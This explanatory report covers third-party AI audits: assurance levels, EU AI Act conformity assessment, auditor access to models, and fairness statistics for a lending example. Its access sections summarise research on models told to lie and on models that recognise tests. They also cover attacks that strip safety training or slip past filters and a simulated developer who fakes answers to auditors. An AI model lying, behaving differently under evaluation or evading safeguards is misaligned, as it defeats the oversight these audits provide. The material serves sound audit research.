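# Third-Party AI Audits: The Access They Need, How They Differ by Sector, and Whether Their Results Can Be Trusted

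## What a third-party AI audit is

In a third-party AI audit, an outsider examines an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation behind it, compares the findings with a stated standard and reports a conclusion. The practice is older in other fields, where accountants audit company accounts for investors and laboratories test electrical goods before shops sell them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observed that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. Demand for AI audits is growing, however. EU law requires the largest online platforms to have yearly audits, New York City requires employers to obtain one for some hiring software, and the developers of the most advanced models invite outsiders to test them. People call all of these "audits", along with much looser exercises,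 so the word needs a definition strict enough to exclude some of them.

### The parts of an audit

An audit has an object, a criterion, evidence, an independent examiner and a reported conclusion. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards for accountants, uses nearly the same list. It adds that such an engagement involves three parties: the practitioner who examines the object, the party responsible for it, and the people who will rely on the result.

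An audit can examine a model (the trained mathematical core of a system), a product built around it, a decision process in which the product is one step, or a whole company. A common mistake, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, is to examine one component soundly and treat the result as a verdict on the whole. For example, a chatbot's model may refuse every dangerous request in a test while its developer stores the model so carelessly that a thief could copy it.

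The criterion is the rule, threshold or claim against which the auditor judges. Accountants expect it to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, according to *The five elements*, a guide from the English chartered accountants' institute (ICAEW). "The system is fair" fails that test because two competent people could apply it and disagree. "The system approves men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other" passes, but many people would dispute that it captures fairness, and an auditor can apply a poor criterion flawlessly.

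An auditor needs enough evidence to support the conclusion and needs to know where that evidence came from. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that the logs behind an opinion usually come from the system under audit, so the auditor should ask who could have altered them. They add that even a genuine record may cover only part of what happened. Their example is a survey of 3,413 public web addresses, which excluded 82 because the readings might have been partial. Of those 82 readings, 74 had stopped at exactly the recording tool's size limit.

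Audits also differ in who does the measuring. Sometimes the company measures its own system and publishes a figure, and the auditor tests whether the figure is right. Accountants call this attestation. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the system.

Several related activities lack one or more of these parts. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as the share of programming tasks it completes. The resulting score becomes audit evidence once someone has set a pass mark. Red-teaming is a deliberate attack on a system to find failures. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but attackers may miss faults because they are tired or short of time. Certification is the decision to issue a certificate, which normally rests on an audit and often concerns a company's management procedures more than any one model. In internal model validation, which is common in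 banks, the examiners work for the company they examine.

A regulatory inspection differs from an audit in that inspectors can compel access, while auditors see what a contract or statute allows. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, allows officials of the European Commission's AI Office to enter the premises of companies they supervise, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They may also appoint independent auditors to help them, so inspectors can use audits in their own work.

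### First, second and third parties

Auditors class audits as first-, second- or third-party by how far the examiner is from the thing examined. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when a hospital tests diagnostic software before buying it. In a third-party audit, the examiner did not build the system and does not sell or use it. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, uses these categories in its draft guideline on auditing management systems. The draft concentrates on internal and supplier audits, and a separate standard covers third-party certification.

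The term "third-party" describes an auditor's position but guarantees little about its independence, which comes in degrees. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale rises from people reviewing their own work, to a separate team in the same reporting line, to an outside firm paid by the auditee, and finally to an auditor appointed and paid by someone other than the auditee, with access rights that a court or regulator would enforce. They place most of today's third-party algorithmic audits at the level where the auditee pays an outside firm.

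### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two audits of the same system against the same criterion can provide different levels of assurance. In a reasonable-assurance engagement, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion directly, for example that the company's figures are correct. In a limited-assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. The usual wording is some version of "nothing has come to our attention".

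According to the IAASB, limited assurance ranges from barely more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable assurance, and where a wrong conclusion would hurt people badly enough, only reasonable assurance may be worth having. For company accounts, the profession uses different words for the two levels. MIA's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), the Malaysian accountancy institute's edition of the framework, reserves "audit" for reasonable assurance and uses "review" for limited assurance, but nobody enforces that distinction in AI.

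Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels. They describe the first as the peak of current practice. The second corresponds to reasonable assurance, the confidence that investors get from an ordinary set of audited accounts. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. On that scale, outside reviews of the leading AI developers had not reached reasonable assurance by January 2026, though readers may well assume they had. Auditors have long used the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertook to check.

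### Four borderline cases

Large banks employ validators solely to check models that their colleagues built. The validators assess each model against written criteria, using ample evidence, and report a verdict. They may see more than any outsider would. ICAEW accepts a similar arrangement as assurance, since the managers who run an operation and the board that answers for the organisation can count as separate parties even though they belong to the same organisation. Good validation can fairly be called an audit, but not a third-party audit, because the validators work for the auditee and outsiders seldom see their reports.

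A journalist who tests a public chatbot is in nearly the opposite position, with plenty of independence from the company but little access. Nobody needs special access to probe a public-facing system, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a chapter from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. If the journalist asks the chatbot 200 questions about voting procedure and checks every answer against the electoral authority's handbook, that is a small third-party audit, and its result applies only to that product in that week. If the journalist instead publishes a dozen alarming answers, the result is an assessment, because there is no criterion and no way to tell how typical the answers are. It may still be very useful. Neither exercise supports a verdict on the company, which may run other systems internally or give selected customers versions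 with fewer guardrails.

An evaluator whom a developer invites in, on terms that let the developer decide what to publish, is the hardest of the four to classify. The evaluator is a third party and may have access that the journalist lacks. But Brundage and colleagues report that such access usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. If the report goes only to the developer, the arrangement looks more like what accountants call consulting, where the two sides agree on the scope and the client gets the benefit. Such work can still make a product safer. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by British and American government institutes that found problems which developers then fixed before release. But the public doesn't get a conclusion that would have been published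 whether or not it favored the developer. An audit report can leave out secrets if it keeps the verdict and the main reasons for it, but the work is not an audit if the developer can veto the verdict.

Last comes the maker who assesses its own product because the law says so.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the maker must show that it meets requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, among others. This procedure, called the conformity assessment, does not always involve an outside examiner, though its name suggests one. The assessment routes below follow the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*.

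| Kind of high-risk system | Who carries out the assessment | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice | The maker alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, where the maker has fully applied the relevant technical standards | The maker alone or a notified body, at the maker's choice | 2 December 2027 |
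| Biometrics, where such standards are missing or the maker applied only part of them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Depends on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an outside organisation that national authorities have designated to examine a maker's quality management system and technical documentation. Biometrics here means identifying people remotely, sorting them into categories by bodily features, and recognising emotions. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use a system that would otherwise go to a notified body, a public supervisory authority examines it instead.

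Whether a company needs an outside assessment depends largely on technical standards. European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request. A biometrics maker that fully follows these, or the Commission's own "common specifications", may use internal control, the Act's term for self-assessment. If product law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside body by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option when it adds AI, as long as it also follows standards that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

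The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office responsible for some of the third-party assessments that the Act requires. These are assessments of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems inside the largest platforms and search engines. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which the company pays directly.

The European Union's legislators also postponed the requirements for the first three rows of the table, which were due on 2 August 2026, because the standards and the national authorities were late. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, systems already on the market before the new date are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them. One unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. High-risk systems meant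 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system that has already been assessed needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified.

Internal control therefore has a criterion, evidence and a conclusion with legal force, but the maker examines its own system. If an employer hears in 2028 that some hiring software has passed its conformity assessment, this will mean that the company selling the software judged it compliant.

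### Training data, weights, activations and scores

An auditor might examine an AI system's training data and its weights. Most modern systems learn from examples, called the training data. For a lender, these might be records of past loans, each marked repaid or defaulted. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called the weights, until the model's predictions fit the examples. The weights then normally stay fixed until someone retrains the model.

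When a new application arrives, the computer combines the applicant's details with the weights in a long chain of arithmetic. The intermediate results are called internal activations, and they change with every applicant. The final result is an output score, such as a 7 per cent chance of default, which the lender's software compares with a cut-off to approve or reject the application. If the cut-off is 10 per cent, applicants at 9.9 and 10.1 per cent get opposite decisions, and an auditor who sees only the decisions cannot tell that their scores were almost identical.

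A chatbot's model computes a raw score, or logit, for each fragment of text that could come next. The software turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. With two candidates, at logits of 2 and 1, the first gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent, and the second gets 27 per cent. Auditors' access ranges from black-box, meaning inputs and outputs only, to white-box, which includes the model's weights and activations.

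### One credit model, three questions

Suppose a lender runs its credit model on 10,000 applications a year and hires an outside auditor.

To check the model's accuracy, the auditor tests the lender's claim that the predicted default rate stays within half a percentage point of the real one. The auditor needs last year's scores and the repayment records that followed, but not access to the model itself. If the model predicted that 4 per cent of approved borrowers would default and 4.2 per cent did, the claim holds. However, the auditor cannot tell whether the model was right about people the lender turned down, because they have no repayment record.

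Repayment records alone cannot show whether the lending system is fair. The auditor also needs to know which applicants belong to which group, and the lender may never have asked. NTIA suggests that input and output data may be enough to look for unlawful discrimination, but it also warns that checking loan recommendations can require personal data about the applicants. Under EU law, a lender may process data on ethnic origin to detect bias only where strictly necessary, and one of the conditions bars other parties from accessing the data, which is hard to reconcile with using an outside auditor. Suppose the auditor gets the data and finds that the lender approved 60 per cent of applicants from one ethnic group and 42 per cent from another. The lender fails if the criterion is equal approval rates. If the criterion is equal treatment of people who would have repaid, the auditor again needs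 repayment outcomes, including those of rejected applicants, which do not exist.

An audit can check whether the lender follows its own policy, which requires little examination of the model. For example, the policy might require a manager to sign off on every loan that staff grant against the model's recommendation. The auditor reads the policy, interviews the loan officers and checks 50 such loans, finding that 12 have no signature. How the auditor picks the 50 matters, because the lender's staff keep the log of exceptions, and a sample from it would miss any loan that nobody entered. A careful auditor starts with the payments out of the lender's accounts, looks up the model's score for each borrower to find loans granted against its recommendation, and checks those loans for a signature.

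## Access to the model: queries, scores and internal workings

The lender's auditor could compare predicted default rates with repayment records without using the model. To test other claims, an auditor has to use the model, so the available evidence depends on the access the developer grants. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a claim that an image classifier stays accurate when pictures contain a specified amount of noise. An auditor can test this by adding the noise and counting the errors, which requires only the ability to submit pictures and read the classifier's answers.

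### Four kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. This is enough to run a set of test questions, compare how the system treats two groups, or try to talk a chatbot into helping with a crime. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the model's weights can also inspect every part. A black-box auditor cannot tell whether a chatbot's refusal came from the model or from a separate filter on its inputs and outputs.

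With grey-box access, the auditor also gets some internal information, most often the scores behind the outputs. The lender's auditor would see 9.9 and 10.1 per cent instead of "approved" and "rejected". Scores also greatly reduce the sampling needed to audit a chatbot. If a particular dangerous reply appears once in a thousand responses on average, an auditor who sees only text may need thousands of attempts to get it. With access to probabilities, the auditor can calculate the chance directly by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's successive fragments. But the auditor must already have that reply in mind, and still can't examine how the model arrived at the scores.

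White-box access covers the weights, the activations and the gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input or weight changed slightly. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or look for signs of a particular concept in the activations. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a few new examples) to see whether an ability the developer suppressed comes back. Auditors cannot tell from the weights why the developer made its choices, or whether customers use the same version. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors check that the audited model matches the deployed one, at their second assurance level and above.

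Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. It can expose a bad decision that would be hard to infer from outputs. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes in ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it. However, auditors cannot determine from documents alone how the finished model behaves, because the same training data can produce models that differ widely in accuracy and fairness, depending on other training choices.

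People define the levels of access differently, especially "grey-box". Brundage and colleagues list logits at their lowest assurance level, before grey-box access begins, while other researchers treat logits as the typical grey-box case. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the logs, prompts and records of actions that a business holds when it runs somebody else's model, and excludes model internals. An audit report that uses the term "grey-box" should therefore list what the auditor could see.

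Outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a developer's own teams may have full access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). The main exception is models whose weights the developer publishes, such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek. Anyone with enough computing power can inspect the internal workings of these models.

### Access levels for the most capable models

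*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to work, then combines them into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to several versions, including one without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; probabilities; sampling settings; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; the filters themselves |
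| Information | Standing instructions to the model; topics in and left out of the training data; safety measures | Methods behind the developer's tests; settings for tools and data access | Full internal test reports; detailed breakdown of the training data; safety training sets |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, where release depends on the result |

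The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the code's three standards, which are best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods. They concede that the code is open to interpretation and that they knew only what companies had made public.

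Even Level 1 gives far more access than an ordinary customer gets, since a public chatbot comes with its filters on and its safety training in place. It is also more than some evaluators got, such as those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 before release and had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted the white-box access that Level 3, the top level, calls for on a closed model by January 2026.

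Audits with deeper access also cost more. Brundage and colleagues' scheme uses queries at the first assurance level, grey-box access at the second and white-box access at the third. They estimate, very loosely, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more.

### The case that queries are not enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading systems had until then relied on queries and limited documentation. Some premises of their argument are much stronger than others.

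Auditors can't try every input, so they have to guess which prompts matter, and a clean result may mean only that they guessed badly. As with red-teaming, queries can therefore prove a fault but not rule one out. Che and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, where they say that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower limit on the worst the model can do. Many audit claims, however, are about averages rather than worst cases. Casper and colleagues say that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing without further assumptions, and random sampling supplies one. If the auditor draws inputs at random from the population that matters, a large enough sample estimates an average closely. Sampling can therefore measure the lender's approval gap between two groups, but it can't settle the worst-case question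 of whether some odd combination of answers on the form would get anybody approved.

Even white-box access does not currently let auditors predict a model's behaviour on whole classes of input. They could do so if they fully understood the model's computations, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up the analysis of those computations is an unsolved problem.

Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box attacks are stronger than black-box ones. With gradients, an auditor can calculate how to change an input to push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. The advantage is large for image models. Gradients are harder to use on text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, and the paper accepts that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. It also reports that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers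 who computed an attack on an open model and then tried it on the closed one. This is good evidence for white-box methods, but it also shows that an auditor without the weights can get some of the benefit, at least while open and closed models share weaknesses.

White-box attacks find things that people would miss, such as strings of gibberish that switch off a model's refusals. They may also help predict failures that the auditor has not found. Che and colleagues attacked language models by altering their weights and activations, and the success of some of these attacks correlated with the success of held-out prompt-based attacks. In another test, a team with the weights and training data found a deliberately planted fault, while a team limited to queries did not.

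Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately. A chatbot might look safe only because a filter catches the model's dangerous answers, so an attacker who got past the filter could obtain them. A developer can address this weakness without giving access to the weights by letting the auditor query the model with its filters switched off, as Level 1 of Charnock and colleagues' scheme provides.

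Query results can also mislead in two ways. The auditor's choice of inputs shapes the result, and a developer who learns the questions in advance can adjust the model's answers without fixing the fault. Only the second problem counts specifically against black-box audits, because a developer may find it much easier to fake an output than a consistent set of internal activations. The first also affects audits that examine the model's internals, since a detector that reads activations depends on the examples its builder chose, sometimes badly.

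The limits of black-box explanations matter most when an audit has to judge a model's reasons. An auditor can change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changes, but this often fails to identify what caused the original decision. Asking a language model to explain itself is no better, since its explanation often doesn't match the computation that produced the answer. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that may tailor its opinions to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with access to the model's activations could train a classifier to tell from them alone whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't using the information, though one classifier's failure might just mean that the classifier was poor. A successful classifier is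 less helpful to the auditor, because a model may register a user's politics without pandering to them.

Finally, they argue correctly that queries offer little help with repairs, but an audit can reach a sound verdict without telling the developer how to fix the problem. Their related point about fine-tuning matters more to the verdict. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. If customers can fine-tune a model, or someone might steal it, an auditor who cannot fine-tune it will miss that risk.

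### The case for queries as a minimum

Cen and Alur instead ask what is the least access that makes an audit meaningful. They consider the training data, the training procedure and the model's "skeleton" (its design without its weights), each of which allows useful checks. For example, when the social network X published its recommendation skeleton, outsiders learned that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed. But models with the same data, procedure or skeleton can behave differently, so only the trained model gives direct evidence of the system's behavior. They therefore set the minimum at black-box access, the weakest form of access to the trained model.

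They also see practical advantages in queries, which reveal less about trade secrets than weights do. The auditor can test situations that have not yet arisen, which is impossible with past records. The same test works on different systems and still works after the developer redesigns the model. Software is also easier to test than people. To audit a human hiring panel this way, the auditor would have to assemble the panel and hand out applications, and its members might behave better than usual because someone was watching.

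Black-box results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice only if the answers come from the deployed model, and the auditor usually has to take the developer's word for that. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that this faithfulness is guaranteed. Some language models can also recognise when someone is testing them, much as a job candidate knows that a hiring panel is assessing them.

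The positions of the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that further access is often needed, for instance where a developer's intent matters legally, and Casper and colleagues say that deeper access is necessary but not sufficient for rigour. Neither paper measures how much an auditor gains from each extra step of access.

### Measuring what access is worth

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) built simulated auditors and varied three resources together: how much of the model's workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing capacity it had.

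Each simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that uses the information available to the auditor to estimate what the audit is meant to determine. Access starts with the model's final output, then adds the raw score or probabilities, then the activations of the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. The researchers added these layers one after another, starting nearest the output. Compute means the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. For every combination of access, compute and number of queries, the researchers trained probes, scored them on cases held back from training and repeated this 64 times. They then drew level curves, which join the combinations that give equally good audits. If a curve runs from much access and few queries to little access and many queries, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries, or the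 reverse.

This laboratory method requires full access to the models and knowledge of the right answers, neither of which a working auditor has.

**Fairness gaps.** In the first task the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for one, so that the gaps varied widely. They gave the probe 4 to 100 queries with the model's responses and measured the average absolute error of its estimates. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A cut of 0.10 is ten percentage points, more than half the gap between the lender's approval rates of 60 and 42 per cent.

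Larger probes also cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, though this may not hold in real audits. An auditor can estimate a gap without a neural network by subtracting one average from the other.

The second task simulated a dishonest developer. When the auditor asked for the model's response to one input, the developer returned its response to another. The researchers chose the substitute input so that the prediction flipped while the model's confidence stayed about the same. They used 1,500 small classifiers, and the probe had to distinguish honest responses from swapped ones.

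The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe's suspicion score is higher for a randomly chosen swapped response than for a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC is not the share of correct verdicts, which also depends on where the auditor sets the threshold for an accusation.

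When the probe received only predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over the other resources, the raw score added 0.08 to AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More data made little difference beyond about 100 queries per model.

The result depends on the simulated developer choosing its substitutes carefully. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone revealed the swap almost every time. But the simulated developer never forged activations, only passed on real ones from the wrong input, and a developer willing to forge them might be harder to catch.

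In the third task, Goyal and colleagues tested how well probes detect lies told by four real language models with published weights, from 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from an existing collection, Liars' Bench. In each one, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. In one example, Llama told the user that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the AUROC for the largest probes, averaged over the four models.

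| What the auditor can see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Plus a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With access to one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers. The 0.90 result already used word probabilities, which many black-box auditors don't get. Further layers added little, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

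The researchers then tested the same probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. In these, the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, deliberately picked a wrong option, or described itself as the opposite of what it normally claims to be. With full access and all the training data, AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. On Llama's deliberately wrong options, the probe with full access scored 0.49, compared with 0.57 when it used only text and probabilities. More training data also tended to make the probes with hidden-layer access slightly worse on new kinds of lies. A plausible reason is that they had partly learned to detect an instruction to lie, which the new cases often lack. An auditor using such a detector could report near-perfect test results and still miss most of the lies the audit was meant to catch.

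### Why the answer depends on the task

An auditor can measure a fairness gap from outputs alone, given enough of them, because the gap is a property of the outputs. To detect a swapped response from predictions alone, the auditor would already need to know what the model should have said, because a bare "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Activations from the layer nearest the input help because they still carry traces of that input. For detecting lies, the wording of a reply offers some clues, but activations offer more, at least for a familiar kind of lie.

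Goyal and colleagues describe the trade-offs as an exchange rate, or how much more of one resource an auditor needs to make up for having less of another. In lie detection, thirty times as many transcripts did not, on average, quite make up for losing access to one hidden layer. They did on Mistral, the smallest of the four models, where 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.88 and 100 transcripts with a hidden layer scored 0.85. For swapped responses, there is no exchange rate at the lowest level of access, because no number of bare predictions helped.

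Charnock and colleagues had written that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable. Their example was hidden triggers planted in a model, which are very hard to find by queries. The measurements suggest that this is true of some audits but too pessimistic about others. Unlimited queries without access to activations are enough for a fairness audit, but not if the auditor suspects the company of doctoring the answers.

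These exchange rates are not yet reliable enough to use in a contract. The classifiers in the first two tasks have five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters each, and the data are artificial. A real credit model may have hundreds of inputs that overlap in complicated ways, and nobody knows whether it would produce the same curves. The researchers also trained the probes on around a thousand models whose true gaps or swaps they knew, whereas the lender's auditor has one model and doesn't know its true gap or swap. Because the level curves show the best of 64 runs, they somewhat overstate what an auditor could achieve with these methods, although a better method might outperform them.

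Goyal and colleagues' experiments also gave auditors no internal access beyond activations. The auditors did not get gradients, fine-tuning, training data or documents, and they could not choose each query based on the last answer. Much of Casper and colleagues' case rests on gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, so nobody has yet measured the value of the access they most wanted auditors to have in a comparable way.

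## Data about people and outcomes

A complete test of a system's accuracy and fairness requires four kinds of records about people: the inputs the system received, the scores or decisions it produced, what happened later, and each person's group membership. Even full access to a credit model's weights would not show an auditor who applied for loans last year or which borrowers repaid.

| Record | The lender's version | What the auditor cannot find out without it |
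|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Income, debts and other details on each application | Whether similar applicants got different decisions |
| Scores or decisions | A 7 per cent chance of default; approved | How the system treated anyone |
| Outcomes | Repaid or defaulted | How often the system was right, overall or for any group |
| Group membership | Ethnic origin, sex, age | Whether groups fared differently |

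The auditor must be able to match all four records for each person, and the records must cover everyone who applied. If the lender's website turns away people below a minimum income before the model scores them, the model's log will omit them, and approval rates calculated from the log will not reflect the income rule.

Lost records of a model's decisions are the easiest to replace, because an auditor who can query the model can run the old inputs through it again, as long as the lender has kept the same version. Data on outcomes and group membership cause most of the problems. Even a complete record of outcomes may measure the wrong thing. One health-care algorithm, for example, predicted patients' costs instead of their illness.

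### Selection rates and error rates

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision. Auditors compare these rates by division or by subtraction:

selection-rate ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

difference in selection rates = highest selection rate − group's selection rate

The lender's approval rates of 60 and 42 per cent give a ratio of 0.70 and a difference of 18 percentage points.

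Error rates also use outcomes. For a lender, within each group:

false-rejection rate = rejected applicants who would have repaid / all applicants who would have repaid

false-acceptance rate = approved applicants who defaulted / all applicants who would have defaulted

The best-known threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure has an adverse impact on a group. The rule is only a rule of thumb, and it gives odd results when approval rates are very high or very low. Approval rates of 98 and 90 per cent pass, with a ratio of 0.92, although the second group is five times as likely to be rejected. Rates of 3 and 2 per cent fail, with a ratio of 0.67, although they differ by only one percentage point.

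The rule's official standing in the United States is also in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, planned to rescind its interpretation of the Guidelines effective January 2027, though National Law Review noted that this would not bind other agencies. New York City's hiring audits use the ratio under a separate local law.

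When an audit covers several groups, someone has to choose which comparison to use. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses the largest disparity across the groups, with a plus or minus sign to show its direction.

An audit can reach opposite conclusions about the same system depending on whether it compares selection rates or error rates. Suppose 80 per cent of one group's applicants would repay and 60 per cent of another's. A perfect model would approve exactly those people and make no errors in either group, but its selection-rate ratio would be 0.75, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a lender would want to know both the overall gap in approvals and the gap among applicants of similar creditworthiness. The paper interprets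 the overall gap as a reflection of inequality in society and the second gap as a measure of the lender's own fairness. This interpretation holds only if the measure of creditworthiness is itself fair.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a system selects 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, which puts it exactly on the four-fifths line. In a small sample, luck could easily hide that gap or create one where none exists. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

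n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent: if the true rates are equal, the test gives a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, meaning that the test detects a real gap of this size four times in five. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group.

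If one group makes up 5 per cent of applicants, the auditor needs about 7,700 applications to find 385 of its members. That is more than nine months of the lender's business. The auditor needs fewer applications if it compares the small group with everyone else instead of with an equal number of people. About 200 members of the small group are then enough, and finding them takes roughly 4,000 applications.

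Detecting smaller gaps takes much larger samples. Detecting a gap between rates of 50 and 45 per cent takes about 1,560 people per group, and detecting half that gap takes about four times as many. Error rates are even harder to measure, because each is calculated from only some of the people in a group. If 4 per cent of a group's applicants would default, the auditor needs more than 9,600 applicants from that group to find 385 who would.

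An audit with 100 people per group would miss a real difference between rates of 50 and 40 per cent about seven times in ten. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore nearly useless unless the report gives the sample size.

An auditor who can query the model can test it without waiting for applicants. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* describes an auditor who chooses queries from a pool of cases, and warns that reliable estimates need even coverage of the groups. Querying saves time when studying how the model decides, but it can't show whether someone repaid a loan.

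### Outcomes that nobody observed

The lender has no repayment records for rejected applicants, which is an example of the selective-labels problem. This problem arises wherever a decision determines whose outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody learns what a defendant detained before trial would have done if released. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed.

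The auditor can still compare selection rates, which do not depend on outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. Accuracy and error rates do depend on outcomes, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair credit models were for all applicants.

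The most cautious remedy is to report a range. For example, the lender might have 100 applicants from each of its two groups. It approves 60 from the first group, of whom 58 repay, and 42 from the second, of whom 40 repay. If none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the false-rejection rate is zero in both groups. If all of them would have, it is 40/98, or 41 per cent, in the first group and 58/98, or 59 per cent, in the second. The first range lies entirely within the second, so an auditor cannot tell from the records which group the lender wrongly rejected more often.

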